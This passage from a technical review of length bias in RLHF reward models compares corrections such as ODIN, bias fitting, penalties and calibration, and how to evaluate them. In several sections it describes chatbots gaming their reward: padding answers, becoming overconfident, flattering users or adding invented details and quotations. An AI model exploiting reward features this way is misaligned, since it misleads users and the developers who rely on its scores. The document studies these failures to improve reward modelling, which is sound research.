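A developer can add comparisons that hold the content fixed, rather than discard existing ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues used their rewriting procedure to produce pairs of answers that differed in length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They labelled the version with more of the feature as the worse answer and fine-tuned their reward models on these pairs along with existing preference data.

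| Average over the five features | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which model and human majority disagree | 39.4% | 32.5% |
| Gap between how often models and people choose the altered answer | 20.5 points | 10.0 points |

Performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. The gap in overall rates halved, but disagreement on individual pairs fell by only about a sixth. This suggests that the models learned to choose the altered answers less often without learning much about which ones people dislike.

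Such pairs teach a reward model that the same content in more words is worse, not that long answers are bad. They are therefore less likely than balancing to harm accuracy, provided that the rewriting preserves the content. However, the developer chooses the labels. People in the same study liked the lists, so marking every list as worse teaches the model a preference that people disagree with. If the developer wants the model to ignore a feature rather than penalize it, labelling the pair as a tie is more appropriate. The method also corrects only the features that someone thought to include.

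Singhal and colleagues tried an easier kind of added pair that needs no rewriting. For a given question, they labelled the answer that had lost as better than an answer that had won on a different question. To rank such a pair correctly, a model has to detect which answer addresses the question. The score's correlation with length fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD. The share of pairs ranked correctly rose by 1.0 point on WebGPT and 2.6 points on Stack, and stayed at 80% on RLCD. They did not design the method to reduce the correlation with length, but it may do so partly because winning answers tend to be longer, so the answer labelled worse in an added pair is often the longer one.

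Results still varied by dataset for chatbots trained with these reward models. On WebGPT, answers averaged 139 tokens instead of 230, with no clear drop in win rate (49%). On RLCD, answers grew to 112 tokens and won only 44% of comparisons with the ordinary chatbot. The pairs take almost no effort to make, so a developer who is retraining anyway can test them.

### Giving length an output of its own

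Another approach keeps all the comparisons but uses a separate model to learn about length. Shen and colleagues trained a reward model of seven billion parameters together with one of 560 million, and combined their outputs to predict the annotators' choices. They added noise to the small model's input so that it could learn only coarse patterns such as length. Then they discarded the small model and trained the chatbot on the large model's score. This design does not restrict the small model to learning only about length.

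Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, made the division explicit. Their reward model has two output layers, or heads, which read the same activations. One returns a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. During training the sum of the two has to predict the choices:

$$L_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_Q(x, y_w) + r_L(x, y_w) - r_Q(x, y_l) - r_L(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

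Two further terms separate the heads:

$$L_L = \big|\rho(r_Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r_L, \ell), \qquad L_O = \big|W_Q W_L^\top\big|$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of tokens in an answer, $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch, and $W_Q$ and $W_L$ are the weights of the two heads. $L_L$ reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score correlates perfectly with length. $L_O$ is zero when the two sets of weights are perpendicular. The complete loss is $L_R + \lambda_L L_L + \lambda_O L_O$, where $L_L$ is summed over preferred and rejected answers. The team set both multipliers to 1. They also fixed the scale of the weights, because setting $W_Q$ to zero would otherwise satisfy both extra terms. Reinforcement learning then uses only $r_Q$.

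On a test set from the OpenAssistant conversations, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while the share of pairs ranked correctly fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. This looks much better than balancing, but the quality head may still favor longer answers to the same question. A batch mixes answers to many questions, and $L_L$ depends on the correlation across all of them. The head can lower that correlation by giving fewer points to every answer to questions that attract long answers, which doesn't change how it ranks the answers to any one question.

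The test results are consistent with some of this having happened. When the preferred answer was longer, the ordinary model ranked 86.8% of pairs correctly and ODIN 82.4%. When it was shorter, the ordinary model ranked 39.3% correctly and ODIN 45.4%. The gap between the two kinds of pair was therefore 47.5 points for the ordinary model and still 37.0 for ODIN, although the pooled correlation had practically vanished. The remaining gap may exist because longer winners are easier to recognise, and a within-prompt correlation would help to settle this.

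Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots whose answers had similar average lengths. Eight students preferred those trained with ODIN to those trained with a length penalty. At 230 tokens, the ODIN chatbot scored 34.6% on TruthfulQA, compared with 33.9% for the one trained with the ordinary reward model, so accuracy did not fall. ODIN suits developers who train their own reward model and would rather not tune a length penalty during reinforcement learning.

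### Fitting the effect of length as a curve

A correlation coefficient measures how well a straight line fits, but length need not affect the score linearly. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, first trained an ordinary reward model, then trained a small network to compute, from an answer's length alone, a value $\hat r$ that correlates as strongly as possible with the score. The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. With this curve, a fixed penalty per token would subtract too little from the shortest answers or too much from the long ones.

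In the final stage the reward model minimises

$$L_{BT} + \big|\rho(r, \hat r)\big|$$

where $L_{BT}$ is the usual loss on comparisons. The two networks take turns, eight steps at a time, so that the curve keeps up as the score changes. The next table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly before and after this correction, which the team call FiMi-RM.

| Base model | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter | All pairs |
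|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7% → 73.6% | 56.9% → 65.7% | 70.1% → 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | 80.9% → 69.1% | 47.6% → 66.4% | 66.4% → 67.3% |

In the same tests, ODIN also ranked fewer pairs correctly when the preferred answer was longer and more when it was shorter, but both changes were smaller. Answers from a chatbot trained by direct preference optimisation, with labels from the corrected Qwen model, averaged 174 tokens instead of 254, and the chatbot's length-adjusted win rate against the starting model rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. The correction requires a third training stage with two networks, so it is worth using mainly if a plot of score against length is visibly curved.

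### Subtracting a fixed penalty

The simplest correction needs no retraining of the reward model. The developer subtracts a constant for every token:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \alpha\, \ell(y)$$

If a reward model gives 0.4 points for every hundred words, as in the *Frankenstein* example, a penalty at the same rate removes the bonus exactly, but choosing $\alpha$ is difficult. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) applied a published value, one point per thousand characters, to 33 reward models. The models' average score on RewardBench rose by 2.18 points, but the effect of a fixed rate depends on the scale of a model's scores. The scores of Eurus-RM-7b spread over hundreds of points, and their correlation with length was 0.31 both before and after the penalty. For Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, the penalty changed the correlation from almost none (−0.04) to −0.30.

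The right length penalty may also change during reinforcement learning, because the relation between score and length shifts as the policy's answers change. Singhal and colleagues tied the penalty to the current spread of the scores, but on WebGPT and Stack the reward then failed to rise. On RLCD, the chatbot's answers shortened from 94 tokens to 72, and it won 44% of comparisons with a chatbot trained without the penalty. Chen and colleagues had more success with a constant they tuned by hand, though ODIN still gave better answers at equal length. A fixed penalty is reasonable for a quick trial with one reward model whose scale the developer knows.

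### Calibrating finished scores

Huang and colleagues estimate the penalty from the scores themselves. They assume that a score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x, y) = r^*(x, y) + b(\ell(y))$$

To estimate $b$ at a given length, the method fits a line through the scores of answers of similar length. It gives the most weight to the answers closest to that length and reduces the weight of outliers on later passes. It then subtracts the line's prediction from the score and repeats the process at every length. Calibrating 300,000 answers takes half a minute on one processor.

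Five made-up answers illustrate how this works. The reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 0.8 points per hundred words. With so few answers, one line fitted to all of them with equal weight can replace the local fits.

| Words | Correct? | Score | Line's prediction | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Yes | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 200 | No | 1.6 | 2.8 | −1.2 |
| 300 | Yes | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
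| 400 | No | 3.2 | 4.4 | −1.2 |
| 500 | Yes | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |

Before calibration, the 400-word wrong answer scored higher than the 100-word correct one. After calibration, every correct answer scores exactly 2 points higher than every wrong one. The line's slope of 0.8 equals the length bonus because correct and wrong answers have the same average length.

The method depends on that condition. Huang and colleagues assume that the lengths of two answers are, on average, independent of which one is truly better. The next table uses the same reward model and lengths, but the three longest answers are now the correct ones.

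| Words | Correct? | Score | Line's prediction | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 200 | No | 1.6 | 2.2 | −0.6 |
| 300 | Yes | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| 400 | Yes | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| 500 | Yes | 6.0 | 6.4 | −0.4 |

The slope is now 1.4, of which 0.8 is the bonus for length and 0.6 reflects the greater accuracy of the long answers. Calibration subtracts both, so the correct 500-word answer ends up scoring below the wrong 100-word one. The five calibrated scores would have been the same if the reward model had ignored length, so calibration can damage the scores of a reward model that has no length bias.

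To address this objection, the team multiplies the amount subtracted by a constant $\gamma$. In the second table, a $\gamma$ of 0.57 would remove the bonus and leave the accuracy. But a developer can't find that value from the scores alone and also needs answers of known accuracy.

On RewardBench, calibration raised the average of the 33 models by 2.93 points, and the worst-affected model lost 1.03. Some of this gain comes from the benchmark itself, where always picking the shorter answer already scores 60%, as Huang and colleagues note. A correction that lowers the scores of long answers will therefore tend to help there, whether or not those scores were too high. The average gain was largest at $\gamma = 1.4$, which more than cancels the correlation with length. The same method applied to counts of headings, lists and bold text gained 1.86 points.

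The results for chatbots are better evidence. The team trained Llama-3-8B by direct preference optimisation on labels from FsfairX. The chatbot's length-adjusted win rate was 41.8% with ordinary scores, 50.0% with penalised scores and 51.4% with calibrated scores. Its average on eight benchmarks, including school mathematics and academic knowledge, fell from 62.7% before this training to 60.5% with ordinary scores, but only to 61.9% with calibrated scores. Calibration is the natural choice for a developer who uses someone else's reward model and has a large batch of scored answers.

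### Letting the correction vary with the question

A request to explain photosynthesis needs more words than a request for the author of *Frankenstein*, and a uniform correction treats them alike. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, start from ODIN's two heads but keep the length head in use. A third head reads only the question and returns a weight $g(x)$, and the final score is

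$$r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + g(x)\, r_L(x, y)$$

so length can count for a lot on one question and hardly at all on another. The network learns $g$ from the same comparisons. The next table shows the team's results on WebGPT, as shares of pairs ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | All pairs | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% |
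| Balanced data | −0.11 | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| ODIN | −0.07 | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| Question-dependent | −0.02 | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% |

ODIN lost 4.3 points here, compared with 0.9 in its own paper, and it now did better when the preferred answer was shorter. The question-dependent model did slightly better overall than the ordinary model. But with Llama-3-8B as the base model, it ranked 63.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 64.5% for the ordinary model. Both uniform corrections did worse than either.

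Bu and colleagues call the pairs in which the longer answer won "length-sensitive" and the others "length-neutral". These labels describe the annotators' choices, not the questions, so the table can't show that $g$ picks out questions that need long answers. In a test that comes closer to showing this, they lengthened one answer and shortened the other in pairs from several Reddit forums, and measured how much this changed the rankings. Across forums, the question-dependent model's sensitivity to length followed the differences in people's ratings more closely than ODIN's did.

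After reinforcement learning, the chatbot trained with the question-dependent reward model gave answers averaging 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary reward model and 206 for ODIN. GPT-4o preferred its answers to the ordinary chatbot's in 37% of cases and preferred the ordinary chatbot's in 28%. The method suits a product that receives both quick factual questions and requests for explanations. It adjusts how much length counts for each question, but doesn't measure whether the extra words add information. If annotators rewarded padding in explanations, $g$ will be high for explanations and padding will raise their scores.

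### Losing accuracy along with length

ODIN, the fitted curve and the calibration are all meant to produce a score that doesn't correlate with length. The earlier regression shows that this can have a drawback. In that example, the reward model's measure of accuracy had a reliability of 0.5, and accuracy had a correlation of 0.3 with length.

| Score | Share of the variation in accuracy that it explains |
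|---|---|
| Best fit, using the reading and length | 52% |
| The reading alone | 50% |
| The reading, with everything that correlates with length removed | 43% |

Dropping length loses 2 points, because length carried a little information that the reading did not include. Forcing the correlation with length to zero loses another 7. Longer answers are more often correct, so the reading correlates with length, and removing that correlation means marking down long answers that are no worse. Balancing caused the same problem in the example with 1,000 pairs.

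Chen and colleagues consider their 0.9-point drop in accuracy insignificant, given that the preferred answer was longer in 66% of their test pairs. Zhao and colleagues argue that when the preferred answer is longer, a model can rank the pair correctly without understanding it, so lower accuracy on those pairs means the model has stopped using length as a shortcut. Both arguments are reasonable, because accuracy here measures agreement with annotators, who may themselves have rewarded padding. But some of the lost accuracy may also have reflected a preference for detail, since Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer. Bu and colleagues blame the loss on treating length the same way for every question.

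The comparisons can't show how much of the loss was padding, but controlled pairs can help. A developer can pair answers with padded versions that add no information, then strengthen the correction ($\alpha$, $\gamma$ or $\lambda_L$) only until padding no longer raises the score. If scores still correlate with length after that, the longer answers may be better, and a stronger correction would start to penalise them.

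## Judging whether a correction worked

Developers usually test a length correction on answers collected before the correction existed. They check that the correlation between score and length has fallen and that a benchmark score has not. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), for example, reports that its correction reduced the correlation from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest of the methods it compared. Squaring these figures shows that length accounted for 28% of the variation in scores before the correction and 22% after.

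Neither check shows what a chatbot will write when it is trained on the corrected score. The same paper also trained chatbots with PPO and reported their answer lengths and results on several benchmarks. Even then, a chatbot that stops padding its answers may learn to raise its score in another way, such as by sounding more certain. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution* and examine it in theory and in experiments in a preprint. Ng and colleagues observe that most published corrections address only one bias, so the others can still be exploited.

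### The possible outcomes

Suppose a developer trains two chatbots from the same starting model with the same KL penalty, one on the original score and one on the corrected score. The correction's outcome depends on how the second chatbot's answers differ from the first's, both in true quality (what the developer wants, such as accuracy) and in spurious features other than the one the correction targets.

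| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

These labels can be misleading. A correction that only makes answers shorter is labeled "no effect", because the definitions give length no value of its own, but a developer whose users want short answers would call it a success. Any change in another spurious feature also counts as substitution, even if it is an improvement, such as a chatbot becoming less overconfident. The direction of each change is therefore worth reporting along with the label.

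### Why fixed data cannot identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from fixed data can reliably distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, even if it uses the true quality of every answer in the data. Their proof compares four cases that differ only in the starting model, with the same fixed data, reward model, correction and KL penalty. Any score on the fixed data is therefore identical in all four cases, but the trained chatbots have different outcomes.

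A small example with two spurious features, length and stated confidence, shows how this happens. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of length, confidence and accuracy, and the correction removes the points for length. In the fixed data, the three properties are uncorrelated. Under the earlier formula for the best policy, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$, up to a constant. If the properties are normally distributed among the starting model's answers, this moves the average of property $j$ by

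$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(\phi_j, r)}{\beta}$$

where $\phi_j$ is the value of the property and the covariance is taken over the starting model's own answers.

Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose the starting model's longer answers tend to be more accurate (correlation 0.5) but less confident (correlation −0.5), perhaps because they contain more caveats. Suppose also that confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. Training on the original score raises confidence by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ standard deviations and accuracy by $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. Without the points for length, both rise by 1.0. The correction makes the trained chatbot more confident and less accurate than it would have been under the original score. The next table adds three other starting models and shows the average shift from training on the original score, then on the corrected one.

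| The starting model's longer answers are | Length | Confidence | Accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 0.5 → −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Success |
| Less accurate and less confident | 0.0 → −1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Contaminated success |
| More accurate and less confident | 1.0 → 0.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
| More accurate | 1.5 → 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

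Length falls by exactly one standard deviation in every row, so a developer who checked only length would think the correction had worked equally well each time. (In the published proof, length and the second feature are positively correlated, so the second feature falls when the correction removes the reward for length. Reversing that correlation, as here, makes the second feature rise and doesn't affect the argument.)

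The theorem shows that fixed data can't settle the question in every case, not that they are useless. It also relies on the fixed answers differing from the starting model's. If they come from the starting model and $\beta$ is known, a developer can weight each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate what training would produce. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained chatbot often gives answers that the starting model rarely writes.

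A second theorem shows that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and the other spurious features in the answers of both trained chatbots. This follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, it is hard to measure true quality and to know which features to include.

Ranking tests also ignore the size of the gaps between scores. If a correction halves every gap, the reward model still ranks every pair the same way, but the chatbot trains as if the KL penalty were twice as strong. With $\beta = 0.04$, a 0.1-point lead multiplies an answer's odds by about 12, and halving that lead reduces the factor to about 3.5. A chatbot trained on the corrected score might change less simply because the scores have shrunk.

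The outcome can also depend on the data used to fit the correction. Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which the score depends on both length and its square. A correction fitted to answers of the same average length as the starting model's removes 1.0 point per standard deviation of length and leads to harmful substitution. A correction fitted to answers 1.5 standard deviations shorter adds 1.4 points per standard deviation, because the score falls with length in that range, and leads to contaminated success.

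### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

To test whether substitution occurs in practice, the team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter chatbot, on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens from each score and trained four chatbots at each penalty, using different random seeds. Each run lasted 600 steps of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers (here, four) to the same question.

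They then tested the chatbots on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset. For each open question, the chatbot gave an answer and the probability that the answer was correct. A language model then checked the answer against the reference answer. Brackets in the next table show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
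|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers without lowering MMLU accuracy, but accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points and stated confidence became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this damage and approved the penalty. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence about where they started, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning in general.

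Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. They point out that reward models tend to give lower scores to hedged answers and that hedges add length, so dropping them avoids some of the length penalty and also tends to raise the reward model's score. This is plausible, but it doesn't account for most of the change. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and only 4 of those points came from higher confidence. The other 15 came from lower accuracy, which a strong penalty might cause even without any shift towards confidence. The team didn't test whether confidence had come to matter more to the score among the trained chatbot's answers, but they suggest doing so by regressing score on stated confidence among answers to the same question, with length held fixed. They also didn't measure whether the chatbots refused more questions.

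The penalty was also strong compared with the increase in length it was meant to correct. Training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens to the average answer, perhaps partly because the team capped answers at 256 tokens during training. A penalty of 4 points brought the average close to its starting value, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance. Clear harm appeared only at 8 points, when answers were shorter than before training. The experiment therefore shows more about the harm from too strong a penalty than about the effect of removing only the excess length.

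The four runs at that strength must have differed widely in accuracy. If they had all been equally accurate, 1,000 questions would have given an interval of about 3 points either side of the average, but the interval was closer to 12. The study used one small chatbot, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it shows that this kind of failure can occur and that common checks can miss it, but not how often it occurs or whether larger chatbots are as vulnerable.

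Other results suggest that a chatbot could exploit many features besides length. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy audited the same reward model by rewriting answers without changing their length. Lamparth and colleagues report that the reward model favoured 10 of the 17 features tested, although a language-model judge rated them unfavourably. These features included invented supporting details and a made-up quotation attributed to a named official. A chatbot that exploited them would give less truthful answers without making them longer.

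A length penalty could also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight chatbots to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the chatbot and the post, replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty would tend to favour them. However, as the penalty increased in the training experiment, there was no clear trend in how often chatbots changed an answer when a user challenged it.

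### Pooled and within-prompt correlations

Huang's calibration, described in the previous section, subtracts a fitted curve of score against length. Lamparth and colleagues tested it on five reward models, using each to pick the best of several answers. On prompts from AlpacaEval, the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the correlation turned negative for three of the four newer reward models and became more negative for the fourth.

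Both results can be true because a pooled correlation mixes differences between answers to the same question with differences between questions. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to the *Frankenstein* question and two essays on the novel written in response to another prompt. It scores the essays higher, and in each pair it scores the longer answer 0.4 points higher. As in the earlier examples, one straight line replaces the fitted curve.

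| Question | Words | Original score | Line's prediction | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 100 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Author | 300 | 1.4 | 1.85 | −0.45 |
| Essay | 500 | 3.3 | 2.85 | 0.45 |
| Essay | 700 | 3.7 | 3.85 | −0.15 |

Across all answers, the fitted line rises by 0.5 points per hundred words, but within a question, an extra hundred words raises the score by only 0.2. Most of the slope comes from the higher scores for essays. After calibration, the pooled correlation between length and score is exactly zero, but the longer answer to each question now scores 0.6 points lower than the shorter one, a penalty larger than the original bonus for length.

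Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same question, so they depend on the 0.6 points rather than the pooled correlation. Fein and colleagues warn that corrections judged by pooled statistics may not carry over to best-of-N selection. The next table shows the results for the calibration and for Fein's method of removing the length direction from the activations. The win rate is the length-adjusted share of comparisons in which answers selected after the correction beat those selected by the original score.

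| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
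| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The calibration made selected answers slightly worse for two reward models and slightly better for two others. On school arithmetic, it raised the within-prompt correlation between length and score for the four newer reward models instead of lowering it. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation rose from 0.030 to 0.146, and the share of selected solutions that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The correlations probably rose because harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, so the fitted curve slopes downwards and subtracting it adds points to long solutions.

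Within-prompt correlations are more relevant than pooled ones, but they don't predict the quality of the selected answers either. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the most negative correlation after calibration, yet its win rate rose. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, removing the length direction brought the correlation almost to zero but produced the lowest win rate in the table.

The comparison may also be unfair to Huang's method. The team subtracted the whole fitted curve for every reward model, whereas Huang and colleagues had made the strength of the correction adjustable for cases where their assumptions fail. In Huang's own experiments, direct preference optimisation with calibrated scores also produced better chatbots. Lamparth and Fein worked on both the new comparison and the rival method that did better in it. These concerns don't affect the arithmetic of pooled correlations, but an independent team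 should repeat the comparison of the methods.

### What published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. They accepted that a correction had worked only if answers from the trained or selecting system showed that true quality had improved and that a stated list of other spurious features had not changed. None of the 30 works met this standard.

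In five of the 30, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for Huang's and Fein's methods the drop appeared only in the new comparison. Another twelve reported better quality but did not measure the other features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in quality on such answers. None of the 30 measured stated confidence on them, although a length penalty is likely to affect it.

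The standard is new and demanding, so these figures don't mean that all 30 corrections failed. Some of the twelve with better quality may well have been clean successes. Zhao and colleagues, for example, found improvements on several benchmarks with both best-of-N selection and direct preference optimisation. That is useful evidence for a developer who cares only about the overall result, even if some other feature changed. But a chatbot's average quality can rise while it becomes more overconfident, and the next round of training may then start from that chatbot.

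### Benchmark scores and training results

Independent evidence suggests that a reward model's benchmark score is an imperfect guide to the quality of the chatbot it will produce. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Ivison and co-workers, who trained the same 13-billion-parameter chatbot with four reward models. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the chatbot with the lowest average result, while one that scored 73.6 produced the chatbot with the highest. However, the four averages were within 1.2 points of each other, each came from a single run, and the larger reward models were used with a weaker KL penalty. The experiment shows that a reward model with a higher benchmark score doesn't always produce a better chatbot, but it can't establish that higher scores usually lead to worse ones.

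In a larger study, Xueru Wen and co-workers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. They used each model for best-of-N selection and PPO, and judged the results by treating each of the other models in turn as the true standard. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results. If accuracy and results are both roughly normally distributed, the more accurate of two reward models would give the better result in about 78% of pairs for best-of-N selection and 72% for PPO. Benchmark accuracy is therefore useful for rejecting poor reward models but less useful for choosing between good ones, since models with similar accuracy gave substantially different results.

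Malik and co-workers, who created RewardBench 2, observed that a reward model with a high score may not lead to good results in PPO training when the reward model and the chatbot were built from different base models. This fits the theorem, in which changing only the starting model changes the outcome.

### What length-controlled AlpacaEval measures

AlpacaEval avoids part of this problem because it evaluates a chatbot's own answers. Its length-controlled version, by Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto, uses a regression to estimate how much differences in length affect the judge's choices, then predicts what the win rate would be if the two chatbots' answers were equally long. A chatbot therefore gains much less from padding its answers than in an ordinary comparison.

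The length adjustment doesn't account for lists, bold text, flattery or confidence, which the judge, a language model, may reward. The benchmark also doesn't check facts. In the earlier experiment with planted preferences for bold text and lists, PPO nearly tripled the chatbot's length-adjusted win rate, but its answers used far more bold text and its mathematics score fell.

Lamparth and colleagues treat such win rates as an approximate measure of true quality, but note that win rates don't measure how other spurious features have changed. It also helps to use a judge whose standards differ from the reward model's, because a judge with the same preferences will approve the same mistakes.

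### A checklist

The next table combines recommendations by Lamparth and colleagues with the controlled tests from earlier sections. A developer should set the tolerances before seeing the results.

| What to measure | On which answers | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of padding and of factual errors on the score | Controlled pairs | Padding no longer raises the score, and errors lower it as much as before |
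| Correlation between score and length within each question | Several answers per question from the starting model | The correlation is closer to zero and has not changed sign, or controlled pairs explain why it should |
| Spread of scores within each question | The same answers | The spread is unchanged, or the developer has adjusted $\beta$ to match |
| Accuracy on open questions with known answers | Answers from chatbots trained on the original and corrected scores | Any fall is within the tolerance |
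| Average length | The same chatbots' answers | Length changes as intended |
| Stated confidence, flattery, formatting and refusals | The same chatbots' answers | No harmful change exceeds the tolerance |
| Accuracy, length and the other features again | New random seeds and a starting model from another family | The conclusions stay the same |

Repeating the runs may matter more than adding questions. If results vary between runs as much as they did in the experiment with the strongest penalty, four runs could be too few to detect a 10-point fall in accuracy. If full training takes too much compute, developers can compare best-of-N selection using the original and corrected scores, but this can reveal only problems that already occur in the starting model's answers. Passing either test is evidence only about the features the developer measured.

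If accuracy falls, the developer should try weaker versions of the correction, such as removing a quarter, half or three quarters of the length bonus. If any weaker version gives more accurate answers than the original score, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing information about quality along with the bias, and adjusting its strength won't fix that.

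## Scoring accuracy, style and length separately

The corrections described so far start from a score that already mixes several properties. Developers can instead give each property its own *attribute score*, such as one for correctness and another for verbosity. They would then see that the long answer about Percy Shelley does well on layout and badly on correctness, which they can't see from a single total. They have to decide which properties to score, who will rate them, and how to combine the scores when training requires one number. Accuracy and length can become mixed again at each of these steps.

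### Rating five properties

The chipmaker NVIDIA has published ratings of this kind. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes 37,120 answers that annotators rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people, instead of one, rate each of 21,362 new answers on the same five properties.

At first, the annotators' agreement on correctness was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The team and its contractor then clarified the instructions, dropped unreliable annotators and removed answers whose helpfulness ratings were more than 2 points apart. This raised agreement to 0.79, but they discarded about half of all the ratings in the process. Zhang and colleagues give the cost of such ratings as a reason for SARM, their readable reward model, which learns its features without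 them.

| Property | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between annotators, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Verbosity accounts for 0.4% of the variation in helpfulness in HelpSteer2, compared with 6.5% in HelpSteer. Wang, Dong and colleagues conclude that verbosity now influences annotators less. But the answers also came from stronger models and averaged 1,493 characters instead of 497, and an extra sentence probably adds more to a short answer than to a long one. The correlation also pools answers to different questions, so it could hide a preference for the longer of two answers to the same question. Anyone can check this by correlating the difference in verbosity with the difference in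 helpfulness in the public data, which has two answers per question.

Annotators can also rate parts of an answer. Wu's method, Fine-Grained RLHF, collects separate feedback on the relevance, factual accuracy and completeness of individual segments. A segment rating would at least record where in a 520-word answer the wrong name occurs.

### Correct answers or blurred ratings

The correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness has two possible explanations. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that nearly all the answers were coherent, so an answer's helpfulness depended on whether it got the facts right. Annotators may instead have formed one overall impression of each answer and used it for both scores, like the crowd workers who marked irrelevant answers as less factual.

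The agreement figures allow a rough test. Suppose helpfulness and correctness were the same property, and separate groups of three people rated each. If two individual annotators agree at a level of $k$, the average of three has a reliability of

$$\frac{3k}{1 + 2k}$$

which is 0.92 for $k = 0.79$. Two such averages with unrelated errors could correlate at no more than about 0.92, yet the reported figure is 0.94. Some errors must therefore have affected both ratings. The margin is small, and the agreement measure is only approximately a correlation, so this is a hint rather than proof.

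An annotator who believes that Percy Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* will consistently rate that wrong answer as both correct and helpful, so shared errors don't show that annotators confuse correctness with helpfulness, either. To find out why the two ratings correlate, a developer could give one group the right answers and ask it to rate only correctness, while another group rates only helpfulness. If the correlation stays high, correctness accounts for most of what people find helpful.

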